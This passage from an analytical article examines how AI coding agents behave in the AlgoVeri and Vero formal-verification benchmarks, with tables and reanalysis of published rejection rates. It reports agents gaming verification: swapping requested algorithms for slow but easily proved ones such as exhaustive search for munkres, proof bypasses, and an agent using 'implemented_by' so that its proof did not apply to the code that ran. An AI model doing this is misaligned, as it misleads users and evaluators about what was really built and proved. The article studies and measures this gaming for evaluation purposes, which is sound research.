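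*LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a more worrying result. Fourteen models judged feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 buggy school programs. They recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with those error rates would reject only about four programs in the example above, where ten should be rejected. Judging feedback to pupils is a different task from recognising quicksort, so the figures may not carry over. But they suggest that false acceptances should be measured separately, because a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most of the programs are good.

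*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) shows that such a measurement can take little work. The paper's judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. Two doctoral students labelled 50 of the reports without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every report the judge had accepted and found one false acceptance. With a sample of only 50, two errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

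The closest comparison to AlgoVeri's judging task is probably *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), in which Gemini 3 Pro judged written solution plans for competitive programming problems. Gemini agreed strongly with an expert on whether a plan was correct, moderately on what was wrong with it, and less on how serious the error was. It had a reference solution to compare against, whereas AlgoVeri's prompt includes only the description and the answer. Research reviewed in *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also indicates that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt matter, so a good result for one judge is weak evidence about AlgoVeri's, which is unnamed.

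Some of AlgoVeri's cases should be easy to judge. A bubble sort, for example, looks very different from a quicksort. Other cases depend on a line or two of code. To tell the Dafny linear search in the AlgoVeri appendix from a binary search, the judge must notice which element the search reads in each round. Edmonds-Karp and a carelessly written Ford-Fulkerson may differ only in whether the path search takes the oldest or the newest node from its list of nodes to visit.

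Careful human readers could also disagree about some cases. Zhao and colleagues count union-find without path compression as a failure. Union-find keeps track of which items belong to the same group, and path compression speeds up later lookups. Whether omitting it makes the program a different algorithm depends on what the description demanded. Another ambiguous case could arise in the Lean version of the longest increasing subsequence task, which supplies its input as a linked list, where reaching position i takes about i steps. A program could follow the usual dynamic programming method exactly but take time proportional to n³ instead of n² because it looks up every element by position. A judge should answer YES if the question is about the method but NO if it is about the running time.

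*AlgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary code without proofs, lists expected and forbidden algorithms for each problem and looks for structural evidence of them in the code. A language model's verdict can serve as a hint, but it is not enough to accept a program. Somebody has to write the structural rules for every algorithm, and an unusual implementation of the requested algorithm might not fit them.

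Another option is to run the program with a time limit. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that writes verified Dafny for competitive programming problems. Its developers translated the verified programs into Python and ran the original tests. Of the 52 medium-difficulty programs that had passed the verifier, six passed the tests, 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. Python and automatically translated code are both slow, so some of the 44 may have used an efficient algorithm. A time limit also can't identify which algorithm was used, because any fast enough maximum-flow program would pass, even if it didn't use Edmonds-Karp.

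## AlgoVeri: how many verified programs the judge rejected

In Dafny, the verifier accepted Gemini 3 Flash's programs for 43 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks, but the judge then rejected 12 of them (28%). In Lean, the judge rejected nine of GPT-5.3 Codex's 18 verified programs. Most of the other reductions were smaller, especially in Verus.

The table below covers a single pass, meaning one run per task of up to 15 rounds (eight for Codex). It includes Gemini, the two GPT models from OpenAI's paid service and four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and Devstral 2 from Mistral. Zhao and colleagues report the percentages, which are shares of all 77 tasks. The last two columns are calculated from those percentages.

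| Language | Model | Verified | Verified and accepted by the judge | Tasks out of 77 (arithmetic) | Share of verified programs rejected (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Gemini 3 Flash | 55.84% | 40.26% | 43 → 31 | 28% |
| Dafny | GPT-5 mini | 41.56% | 30.47% | 32 → 23 or 24 | 25–28% |
| Dafny | Qwen3-235B | 25.32% | 18.31% | 19.5 → 14.1 | 28% |
| Dafny | Qwen3-Next-80B | 23.77% | 17.27% | 18.3 → 13.3 | 27% |
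| Dafny | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.04% | 13.51% | 16.2 → 10.4 | 36% |
| Dafny | Devstral 2 | 9.09% | 6.10% | 7.0 → 4.7 | 33% |
| Verus | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.97% | 24.68% | 20 → 19 | 5% |
| Verus | Qwen3-235B | 9.48% | 9.09% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 4% |
| Verus | Devstral 2 | 8.05% | 7.27% | 6.2 → 5.6 | 10% |
| Verus | GPT-5 mini | 7.79% | 6.49% | 6 → 5 | 17% |
| Verus | GPT-OSS-120B | 7.66% | 7.01% | 5.9 → 5.4 | 8% |
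| Verus | Qwen3-Next-80B | 7.66% | 6.49% | 5.9 → 5.0 | 15% |
| Lean | GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.38% | 11.69% | 18 → 9 | 50% |
| Lean | GPT-OSS-120B | 12.60% | 7.01% | 9.7 → 5.4 | 44% |
| Lean | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.09% | 7.79% | 7 → 6 | 14% |
| Lean | GPT-5 mini | 5.19% | 5.19% | 4 → 4 | 0% |
| Lean | Qwen3-235B | 3.77% | 3.77% | 2.9 → 2.9 | 0% |
| Lean | Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.64% | 3.51% | 2.8 → 2.7 | 4% |
| Lean | Devstral 2 | 3.51% | 3.38% | 2.7 → 2.6 | 4% |

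The open-weight models have fractional task counts because their scores are averages. Each count is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests an average over ten runs.

The table's figure for GPT-5 mini's accepted share in Dafny, 30.47%, can't be right and is probably a misprint. It corresponds to 23.46 tasks, while 23 tasks would be 29.87% and 24 would be 31.17%. It doesn't fit an average over ten runs either, and all of GPT-5 mini's other scores match whole tasks. The judge probably rejected eight or nine of the model's 32 verified programs.

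Zhao and colleagues describe Gemini's loss in Dafny as a drop of about 15%. This is the percentage-point difference between the two scores, so it is a share of all 77 tasks, including the 34 where Gemini had no verified program to judge. The 28% is more relevant to someone who already has a verified program, because it is a share of verified programs only.

AlgoVeri also calls the gap between the two scores consistent. This is true in Dafny, where every model lost at least a quarter of its verified programs in a single pass. It is less so in Lean, where two of the seven models lost nothing and two more lost a tenth of a task on average.

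### What the gap includes

The judge rejects library calls and proof bypasses as well as substitutions, so the gap doesn't measure substitutions alone. Zhao and colleagues read the outputs and identified two kinds of failure: proof bypass and "algorithmic degeneracy", which means verifying a simpler version of the requested algorithm. They don't say how many rejections belong to each.

Write R for the number of rejected programs. It is the sum of the substitutions that the judge caught, the library calls L, the bypasses B and the faithful programs rejected by mistake, E. If the judge also missed M substitutions, the true number is

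T = R − L − B − E + M.

R is therefore an upper estimate of the number of substitutions among verified programs, provided the judge missed no more substitutions than the number of programs it rejected for other reasons. For Gemini in Dafny, R is 12. If the judge made no mistakes and half of those 12 programs were bypasses, the substitution rate would be six out of 43, or 14%. If all 12 were bypasses, the rate would be zero, and the published scores don't rule that out.

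The paper's one example of a substitution found in the outputs is union-find without path compression. The paper does not identify the model or language, or report how often this substitution happened. Leaving out path compression departs less from the requested algorithm than submitting a bubble sort for a quicksort, which the paper gives only as an illustration, not as a reported output.

The automatic check let some bypasses through to the judge, since they appear among the verified programs. Zhao and colleagues published their data and evaluation code, so other researchers could rerun a few models, search the rejected programs for `assume` and `sorry`, and read the rest by hand. For Gemini in Dafny, they would have to read roughly a dozen programs.

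Even a perfect split would describe only the programs that passed the verifier. A model might switch to an easier algorithm and still fail to prove it, and that attempt would not appear in the scores. Because an easier algorithm is more likely to pass, substitutions should be more common among verified programs than among all attempts. Suppose a model substitutes on 14 of the 77 tasks and verifies 12 of those programs, while verifying 31 of the 63 programs that follow the instructions. Substitutes then make up 18% of its attempts but 28% of its verified programs.

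The scores can't show why a model wrote a different algorithm from the one requested. Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap as models trying to "game for the verification success", but a model that misread the description, or left out path compression because many textbook versions omit it at first, would receive the same verdict as one that gave up on the harder proof.

### One pass and ten passes

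In the open-weight models' ten-pass results, a task counts as verified if any of the ten runs produced a verified program, and as accepted if the judge accepted any of those verified programs.

| Model | Language | Verified in ten passes | Accepted in ten passes | Tasks out of 77 (arithmetic) | Share of verified tasks with no accepted program (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Dafny | 44.16% | 28.57% | 34 → 22 | 35% |
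| GPT-OSS-120B | Verus | 12.99% | 10.39% | 10 → 8 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Lean | 25.97% | 14.29% | 20 → 11 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | Dafny | 32.47% | 29.87% | 25 → 23 | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Verus | 12.99% | 12.99% | 10 → 10 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Lean | 6.49% | 6.49% | 5 → 5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Dafny | 35.06% | 33.77% | 27 → 26 | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Verus | 11.69% | 10.39% | 9 → 8 | 11% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Lean | 5.19% | 5.19% | 4 → 4 | 0% |
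| Devstral 2 | Dafny | 33.77% | 18.18% | 26 → 14 | 46% |
| Devstral 2 | Verus | 14.29% | 12.99% | 11 → 10 | 9% |
| Devstral 2 | Lean | 6.49% | 6.49% | 5 → 5 | 0% |

In Dafny, the three models had similar shares after one pass. With the extra passes, GPT-OSS-120B's share barely changed, from 36% to 35%, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 28% to 8% and Devstral's rose from 33% to 46%.

The two measures answer different questions. Let v be the chance that one run on a task gives a verified program, and f the chance that it gives a verified program the judge accepts. If the runs are independent, the chances of at least one in ten are

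1 − (1 − v)¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰.

If each run has a probability v = 0.6 of producing a verified program and f = 0.3 of producing one that the judge also accepts, the judge rejects half of the verified programs. After ten runs, the task is almost certain to count as verified and has a 97% chance of counting as accepted, so the gap nearly disappears. If f is zero, no number of runs closes the gap. The ten-pass gap therefore consists of tasks on which the model produced verified programs but the judge accepted none of them.

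Qwen3-235B had only two such tasks in Dafny. Its averages amount to 195 verified programs over ten runs, of which the judge rejected 54. The two tasks can account for at most 20 of those rejections, assuming the averages and the ten-pass score come from the same runs. At least 34 of the 54 were therefore on tasks where the model wrote and proved an accepted program in another run. The same calculation for Qwen3-Next-80B gives at least 40 of 50.

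Devstral had 12 tasks in Dafny with no accepted program, but it also had far fewer verified programs per task than Qwen3-235B. Over ten runs, it produced 70 verified programs across 26 tasks, an average of fewer than three per task, while Qwen3-235B averaged nearly eight. The judge rejected 23 of Devstral's programs in total, so the 12 tasks averaged fewer than two verified programs each. With more runs, some of those tasks might well have had an accepted program.

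GPT-OSS-120B also had 12 such tasks, and it averaged about five verified programs on each of its 34 verified tasks. If the judge were equally likely to reject a program on every task, at 36%, it would reject all five programs for a task less than 1% of the time. So either the rejections were concentrated on particular tasks, or many of those 12 tasks had only one or two verified programs. The published averages are consistent with both.

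With the Qwen models, a user who accepts the first program that verifies would receive a substitute at a rate closer to the one-pass figure than to the low ten-pass figure. The other nine runs help only if somebody checks the verified programs and picks the one that follows the instructions.

Filtering also changes which model looks best. Before filtering, GPT-OSS-120B led the open-weight models in Dafny with 34 tasks in ten passes. After filtering, both Qwen models were ahead of it, and Devstral had fallen well behind.

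### Do stronger models substitute more?

In the Lean results, the judge seems to reject a larger share of verified programs from stronger models. Codex verified the most programs in a single pass, and the judge rejected half of them. GPT-OSS-120B verified the second most, and the judge rejected 44%. It rejected almost none from the four weakest models.

The pattern does not hold in Dafny. Gemini verified six times as many tasks as Devstral, but the judge rejected 28% of Gemini's verified programs and 33% of Devstral's. The other four models' rejection rates range from about 25% to 36% and do not follow model strength. Gemini's loss is larger in percentage points, 15.6 against 3.0, only because it had more verified programs.

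The Lean samples are also too small to support strong conclusions. Gemini has only seven verified programs in Lean, so each one makes up 14% of its total. If Codex and Gemini had the same underlying rejection rate, a difference at least as unusual as Codex's nine rejections out of 18 against Gemini's one out of seven would occur about 18% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. This test assumes that the tasks are independent, but they probably aren't, because a bubble sort with a valid proof could pass several sorting tasks whose specifications require the same output.

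Another possible reason the judge rejected none of the weak models' programs is that these models, with three or four verified programs each, solved only the easiest tasks, where the requested algorithm is already the simplest one, such as linear search. A stronger model can also handle tasks where a simpler algorithm is available, so it has more opportunities to substitute one.

Codex also had eight rounds where the other models had 15, and it isn't clear whether this raises or lowers its rate. With fewer rounds, a model has less time to abandon a difficult algorithm after several errors, but it also has less time to finish the algorithm's proof, which could raise the proportion of easy programs among those that verify. Codex's Lean result is a single score obtained with fewer rounds, so it is weak evidence about stronger models in general.

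### Dafny, Verus and Lean

The difference between Dafny and Verus is better supported. All six models given 15 rounds had a higher rejection rate in Dafny than in Verus. Across their pooled one-pass results, the judge rejected about 29% of the verified programs in Dafny and 8% in Verus. The specifications match in the two languages, so a looser contract in Dafny can't be the reason for the difference.

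The two percentages cover different sets of tasks, however. Gemini verified 43 tasks in Dafny and only 20 in Verus. If those 20 were all among the 43, and the judge rejected the program for only one of them, the same one in both languages, then the other 23 Dafny programs would include 11 rejections, almost half. The two languages would have the same rejection rate on the tasks they shared, and Dafny's overall rate would be higher only because of the extra tasks Gemini verified in it.

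Testing this requires comparing the languages' results on each task. Such data seem to be scarce even among people who work on the benchmark. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which describes a system that proves existing programs correct in Lean, lists the lack of per-task AlgoVeri outcomes across systems as a limitation.

Devstral's results provide some evidence that the language itself affects the rejection rate. Over ten runs, Devstral verified 62 programs in Verus and 70 in Dafny, but the judge rejected six of the Verus programs and 23 of the Dafny ones. The verified programs could still come from different tasks in each language, and repeated runs on the same tasks are not independent observations. Even if the language does affect the rate, the extra rejections in Dafny could be bypasses rather than substitutions.

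Lean can't be ranked consistently against Dafny by rejection rate, because the order is different for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini. GPT-OSS-120B was also the only one of the six models to verify more tasks in Lean than in Verus, 12.60% against 7.66%. After the judge's rejections, both scores were 7.01%.

Lean normally requires more explicit proof, so an advantage that disappears under inspection suggests bypasses or calls to Lean's extensive library more than a preference for slow algorithms. The judge might also have wrongly rejected programs because of the `sorry` placeholders already in the task files. Any of these would widen the gap even if no algorithm had been substituted, and they could also explain Codex's nine rejections in Lean.

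### The revised paper and later models

Zhao and colleagues first released their results in February 2026, without GPT-5.3 Codex. The June revision added that model, but its appendix on model versions still omits it. Gemini's accepted scores did not change between versions, and the abstract on the ICML page repeats them. Neither version separates substitutions from bypasses.

In *Maestro*, published in October 2026, ordinary coding agents running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69 to 71 of the 77 tasks in Lean. Gemini 3 Flash had earlier verified seven. A rejection rate measured on the new agents would cover nearly the whole benchmark, so models would be compared on mostly the same tasks. But the main results give one total for each agent, not separate totals before and after a check on the algorithm.

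Li and colleagues did require the right algorithm when they ran AlgoVeri in Lean with four slightly older models in August. They had seen agents satisfy specifications with impractical programs, including exponential-time ones, which they attributed to the lack of explicit complexity requirements in AlgoVeri and VERINA. They therefore gave every task an instruction stating the expected method or running time. A solution counted only if Lean accepted it and it followed the instruction. Ordinary agents solved 26 to 30 of the 77 tasks under this rule.

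If they are right about the original tasks, some of the programs that AlgoVeri's judge rejected may have broken no clear instruction.

Claude Opus 4.7 was credited with solving 30 tasks in the August experiment, and Claude Opus 4.8 with 69 in October. These totals don't show how much of the gap is due to substitution, because the agents differed in more than the rule for counting a solution. The October agent used a newer model and had a set of Lean skills. The August agent had Lean tools but no such guidance, and was limited to $30 and three hours per task. Isolating the effect of the rule would require counting the same set of verified programs twice, with and without the check on the algorithm, but the results of each experiment include only one count.

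## Vero: agents that rewrite a software library so that it can be proved

AlgoVeri's scores show how many verified programs the judge rejected, but not whether the models could have proved the requested algorithms correct. Vero, a benchmark from August 2026, offers a way to test this for whole software libraries. Each agent attempts every library twice, once with an implementation supplied and once free to write its own. The Vero team read some of the agents' code and found several substitutions, including one in which GPT-5.5 replaced a binary search with a linear scan.

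### The same specifications in two modes

Vero consists of 43 software repositories in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The average repository has 63 and the largest has 203. Thirteen repositories are translations of projects that people had already verified in Dafny, Verus or Coq. The other 30 come from ordinary Python code, such as a calendar module and a library for shortest paths. For each repository, the team fixed the names and types of the functions, wrote a reference implementation and stated the specifications.

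An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run Lean and respond to the errors. The team tested four configurations and gave each 90 minutes per repository. Two used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one at medium and one at "xhigh" reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The other two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, both at xhigh.

In proof-only mode, the agent receives the reference implementation and must prove that it meets the specifications. In code-and-proof mode, the agent also writes the implementation. Each benchmark that Li and colleagues compare has only one kind of task.

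Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how much the choice of implementation affects what an agent can prove. The specifications, agent and time limit are the same in both, so if an agent proves an optimality theorem about its own program but not about the reference, the change of program is a likely reason. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because writing an implementation also takes time and each configuration had only one run per repository in each mode.

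A run counts as a full solve if the agent proves every specification in the repository. The team preferred this to partial credit because the agent's program might violate an unproved specification.

| Configuration | Full solves, code-and-proof | Full solves, proof-only | Specifications proved, code-and-proof | Specifications proved, proof-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 27 | 25 | 2,362 | 2,320 |
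| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 | 1,610 | 1,970 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 2 | 6 | 1,759 | 1,629 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 | 1,270 | 1,237 |

Ten of the repositories were not fully solved by any configuration in either mode. A later system does about as well as the best of these configurations in proof-only mode, where it can't substitute an algorithm because the implementation is fixed. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, report that it solved up to 60.5% of the proof-only tasks, or 26 of the 43 repositories.

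### Sortedcontainers: a scan in place of a binary search

Sorted Containers is a Python library for collections that stay in order as a program adds and removes items. Speed is a large part of its purpose. According to the documentation that Debian distributes with it, a single ordinary list would become sluggish beyond ten thousand items, so the library uses a list of shorter lists. Sorted Containers' *Performance at Scale* describes how the library places a new item with two binary searches, one to pick the sublist and one to find the position inside it. With n items in sublists of about m each, the searches take about log₂(n/m) + log₂ m = log₂ n comparisons, as many as one binary search over the whole collection.

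Vero's Lean version also uses binary search. With the standard tests written out and the types simplified, the reference function looks like this:

```
def search (lst) (value) (lo hi : Nat) : Nat :=
  if lo < hi then
    let mid := (lo + hi) / 2
    if lst[mid] < value then search lst value (mid + 1) hi
    else search lst value lo mid
  else lo
```

In code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) wrote a linear scan. In the same simplified notation:

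```
def scan (value) : List → Nat
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => if x < value then scan value xs + 1 else 0
```

The second case splits a list into its first element `x` and the rest, `xs`. On the list 2, 5, 5, 8, 13 with target 6, the scan adds one for each of the first three elements and stops at 8, so it returns 3, the same as binary search.

A proof about `scan` can follow the structure of the list. The claim is that `scan` meets the specification of `FirstAtLeast` on any sorted list. For an empty list there is nothing to check. For a list that starts with x, there are two cases:

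- If x is below the target, the result is one more than the result for `xs`. The claim already holds for `xs` by induction, and putting x in front only shifts every position by one.
- If x is at least the target, the result is 0. The list is sorted, so every later element is also at least the target.

The same induction doesn't work for `search`, which keeps the whole list and changes `lo` and `hi`. The agent first has to find a more general statement, which is that `search` returns the right position whenever `lo` and `hi` satisfy the window invariant of the Dafny binary search (every value before the window is below the target, and no value after it is). The original claim is the case where `lo` is 0 and `hi` is the length of the list. The proof then proceeds by induction on `hi − lo`.

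GPT-5.5 also wrote an insertion sort, which sorts the tail of a list and then inserts the first element where it belongs. Its proof needs one fact, that insertion keeps a sorted list sorted, and then another induction on the list.

The agent proved all 49 specifications for these programs and 24 for the reference. Vero reports that their lookups take O(n) time instead of O(log n), and that building the collection takes O(n²) instead of O(n log n). For 10,000 items, insertion sort can need about 50 million comparisons, while an O(n log n) sort needs roughly 130,000.

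Replacing binary search with a scan may slow lookups less than it seems. The reference function takes a Lean `List`, a linked list in which reaching a distant position is slow. If the reference reads elements by position, a binary search over n items follows between n and n log₂ n links, while the scan follows at most n. The scan makes many more comparisons, but it could be faster in Lean if comparisons are fast. The Vero team doesn't report timings for either program. A port of the scan back to Python, where a list gives immediate access to any position, would lose the full advantage of binary search.

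The gap between 49 and 24 also overstates the effect of the missing invariant, because GPT-5.5 (xhigh) didn't attempt the other 25 specifications. The Vero paper states that these 25 need the window invariant and that no configuration supplied it. But Claude Opus 4.8 proved 40 of the 49 against the same reference, so it must have proved at least 16 of the 25. Either those 16 didn't need the invariant, or Opus found it.

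### Munkres: trying every assignment

The clearest case is *munkres*, a library for the assignment problem. Given a table of what each worker would charge for each job, the task is to give every worker a different job at the lowest total cost. Take three workers with these prices:

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Worker 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

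Choosing the smallest entry, 0, first gives a total of at least 6. The optimum is 5, with worker 1 on job 2, worker 2 on job 1 and worker 3 on job 3.

The reference uses the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows as a modest power of the number of workers. One way to see why it works is to attach a number uᵢ to each worker and vⱼ to each job, chosen so that uᵢ + vⱼ is never more than the price cᵢⱼ. Any complete assignment p, which gives worker i the job p(i), then satisfies

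Σ cᵢ,ₚ₍ᵢ₎ ≥ Σ uᵢ + Σ vⱼ,

because each job appears exactly once on the left. If the algorithm finds an assignment that uses only pairs where the price equals uᵢ + vⱼ, its total equals the lower bound, so nothing can be cheaper.

The Lean version implements this as a six-state machine that marks entries of the table and covers rows and columns. It takes 409 lines and has 38 auxiliary definitions. A proof of optimality has to relate these marks to the lower bound and show that every step preserves the relation. The main loop also has a fixed maximum number of steps, so the proof must show that the loop doesn't stop too early.

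GPT-5.5 at both settings and Claude Opus 4.8 all avoided this. Each wrote a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and keeps the cheapest. The central function, with shortened names, is:

```
def best (M) (b) : List → Assignment
  | []      => b
  | p :: ps => if cost M p < cost M b then best M p ps
               else best M b ps
```

Here `M` is the price table and `b` is the cheapest assignment so far. For the table above, the program computes the six totals 6, 11, 5, 9, 7 and 6, and returns the assignment that costs 5. The agent must prove that the result costs no more than `b` or any assignment in the list. This is obvious for an empty list. For a longer one, the function keeps the cheaper of `b` and `p` and continues, so the claim follows from the claim for the shorter list. The agent must also prove that the list contains every assignment, but it doesn't need the numbers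 uᵢ and vⱼ.

With n workers there are n! assignments, which is about 3.6 million for ten workers and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Checking every assignment for twenty workers would take 77 years at a billion per second, but the program would run out of memory much sooner because it builds the complete list before comparing anything. The Vero team calls the program unusable in production.

In proof-only mode, all four configurations proved the same number of specifications, 12 of 19. The seven they missed were about optimality and bounds on the total cost. The three configurations that wrote the exhaustive search proved all 19. Chance is unlikely to explain why agents with different abilities failed on the same seven specifications and why three of them succeeded in the same way, so munkres is better evidence than sortedcontainers that the algorithm itself was the obstacle.

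### Sequences and linked_list: borrowing a sort from the library

Two more substitutions replaced handwritten code with Lean's merge sort. In *sequences*, a translation of part of Dafny's library, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) implemented the sorting function as a single call to `List.mergeSort`. In *linked_list*, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same function to merge lists. The agent could cite Lean's correctness theorems for the function instead of finding an induction for the curator's recursive definition.

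The effect was large for Sonnet 5, which proved all 109 specifications of linked_list with the library function but only 81 with the reference. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) proved all 84 specifications of sequences with either one. Two other agents, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) and Opus 4.8, proved everything about the handwritten linked_list code in proof-only mode.

The Vero team describes all the substitutions as trading efficiency for provability, but that description doesn't clearly fit these two. Lean's merge sort takes on the order of n log n steps, and the team gives no evidence that the code replaced by merge sort was faster. A programmer might well prefer the library call, though AlgoVeri's judge has instructions to reject such calls.

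### How often it happened

The Vero team reports five substitutions among 172 pairs of one repository and one agent configuration. The team didn't read all 172 submissions. It set out to read the 13 code-and-proof full solves for which the same agent had no full solve in proof-only mode, so the five substitutions shouldn't be read as a rate of 3%.

| Repository | Configuration | Agent's program | Specifications proved, code-and-proof | Specifications proved, proof-only |
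|---|---|---|---|---|
| munkres | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Exhaustive search | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| munkres | GPT-5.5 (medium) | Exhaustive search | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| munkres | Claude Opus 4.8 | Exhaustive search | 19 of 19 | 12 |
| linked_list | Claude Sonnet 5 | Library merge sort | 109 of 109 | 81 |
| sequences | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Library merge sort | 84 of 84 | 84 |
| sortedcontainers | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Linear scan and insertion sort | 49 of 49 | 24 |

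The table's sixth row is sortedcontainers, which the published count leaves out and the team describes separately. The first five rows add up to the published totals of 250 specifications proved in code-and-proof mode and 201 in proof-only mode. With sortedcontainers, the totals are 299 and 225, and the number of repositories rises from three to four.

The sequences run doesn't fit the team's selection rule, because it was a full solve in both modes. GPT-5.5 at medium effort does fit, with 84 specifications against 25, so the team may have named the wrong configuration. But the published total of 201 adds up only with the xhigh score.

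Five of the 13 runs that meet the rule (38%) contain a documented substitution: three for munkres, one for linked_list and one for sortedcontainers. These runs are not typical, because the team looked for cases where success coincided with the freedom to write an implementation. The rule excluded the other 26 code-and-proof full solves because each had a matching full solve in proof-only mode. An agent can still make a substitution in such a case, as the sequences run shows if the team named the right configuration. At least six of all 39 full solves in code-and-proof mode (15%) used a different algorithm or a library routine, and the real share could be much higher.

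The rule also didn't cover the 133 unfinished code-and-proof runs, so an agent that replaced a hard algorithm and then failed to prove one last specification wouldn't appear in any of these counts.

Even this small number affects the comparison between modes. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) had 27 full solves when it wrote its own code and 25 when it didn't. Most of the measured benefit of writing its own code came from munkres and sortedcontainers, where it avoided the hard algorithm. Without those two repositories, it would have 25 full solves in each mode, and the lead in specifications proved when it wrote its own code would shrink from 42 to 10.

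### Full credit for a slower program

Vero gives substitutes the same score as any other solution. It calls each one "behaviorally correct rather than a shortcut", since the program meets all the specifications. It acknowledges that a full solve does not establish properties the specifications leave out, and names running time as the most important of these for a library of data structures. Whether a substitute counts as gaming the benchmark depends partly on what the agent was supposed to deliver, and Vero compares substitutes with the reference code rather than with an instruction to use a particular method.

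Before grading, Vero copies only the parts the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh version of the repository, so the agent can't weaken a specification. It then rejects any proof that depends on axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. This check rejected 368 specification results, mostly because agents had used `native_decide`, which settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having Lean's kernel check a proof. The claims could be true, but Vero requires a kernel-checked proof.

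A third check looks for definitions that make what Lean proves differ from what the program does. For example, an agent could define "less than or equal to" so that it is true of any two numbers, which would make every list count as sorted. Rules catch the most obvious cases, and a language model judges the rest.

One trick the team found during development is nearly the reverse of algorithm substitution. In *dijkstar*, a shortest-path library, an agent defined the cost of a path as whatever value the specification requires, without any procedure for finding it, which made the proof trivial. The agent used a Lean attribute called `implemented_by` to make the compiled program run a real shortest-path algorithm instead. The results matched the reference on all 20,440 graphs the team generated, but the proof didn't apply to the code that ran. Vero now voids any run that uses the attribute in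 its implementation files.

A program that was fast and apparently correct scores zero because nothing has been proved about it, while the exhaustive search for munkres gets full marks even though it is too slow to use for twenty workers. This scoring is consistent if the aim is to measure proofs, but it gives an agent trying to maximise its score no reason to prefer the Hungarian algorithm.

Vero's audit of its own specifications doesn't help with this either. Agents can submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violates it, and the team found and repaired 38 faulty specifications that way. But permitting a slow program is neither of these faults, so agents can't report it through the audit.

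### When writing the code makes the task harder

The freedom to choose an implementation often didn't help. In 17 pairs of agent and repository, the agent fully solved the repository in proof-only mode but not in code-and-proof mode, and in 13 the reverse happened. Only GPT-5.5 (xhigh) gained more full solves than it lost from this freedom, gaining eight and losing six. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 gained two and lost six. Opus 4.8 gained two and lost four, and Sonnet 5 gained one and lost one.

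Part of the reason is that proof-only mode starts from a repository that already compiles. In code-and-proof mode, one unfinished function can stop the repository from building, which results in a score of zero. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of the 127 specifications in *huffman*, a compression library, when it had the reference code. When it wrote its own code, it left three functions empty and scored zero. Seven of the 344 runs ended with a broken implementation like this.

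Time was a bigger problem for Opus. Of the 1,095 specifications it failed to prove in code-and-proof mode, it hadn't attempted 1,074. It was slow to produce its first proofs, and having to write the program delayed them further. An agent in this position might benefit from choosing an easier algorithm, but it has to complete a program first.

The scores also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. GPT-5.5 at medium effort proved 139 of the 191 specifications in *arithmetic* with its own code and all 191 with the reference. On *verdict*, which checks security certificates, it proved 109 of 119 with its own code and none with the reference. Because each mode had only one run, a difference in a single repository is weak evidence unless someone has read the code or, as with munkres, several agents show the same pattern.

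### Agents choose early and rarely reconsider

Vero also tracked how much code and proof each agent had written throughout the run. In every configuration, the median implementation reached its final size within the first 45 minutes, while the proofs kept growing until the deadline. GPT-5.5 (xhigh) reached its median of 65 lines of implementation by minute 30, and its proofs grew from 883 lines to 1,077 in the remaining hour. Sonnet 5 added only five lines of implementation after minute 60, while its proofs nearly doubled in length.

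AlgoVeri left open whether a model starts with an easy algorithm or switches to one after its proofs fail. Vero concludes that agents treat the implementation as fixed and keep working on the proof when they get stuck. This suggests that substitution is mostly an early decision, made because the model expects the proof to be hard or simply writes the most direct program that fits the specification.

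The timing data are inconclusive, though. An agent can replace one 65-line program with another of the same length, and a few late rewrites would barely change a median over 43 repositories. The team doesn't report when the agents wrote the exhaustive search for munkres or the scan for sortedcontainers.

One failed run shows how firmly an agent can stick to its first version. In *galoistools*, a library for polynomial arithmetic, Opus 4.8 wrote a function that removes leading zeros. The specifications used a different function with the same behaviour, so the agent needed to prove that the two always agree. It left behind 76 scratch files, 16 of which contain attempts at this lemma, with the same statement and different proof steps. It finished with 17 of 48 specifications. The agent was free to rewrite its function to match the one in the specifications, which would have made the lemma immediate.

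The Vero paper suggests that after repeated failures an agent should reconsider the definition as well as the proof. In galoistools, this would have brought the agent's program closer to the reference. But an agent following the same advice on a half-proved Hungarian algorithm could replace it with a program that tries every assignment, unless the task or the scoring discourages that.

### Proving a faster program equal to the slow one

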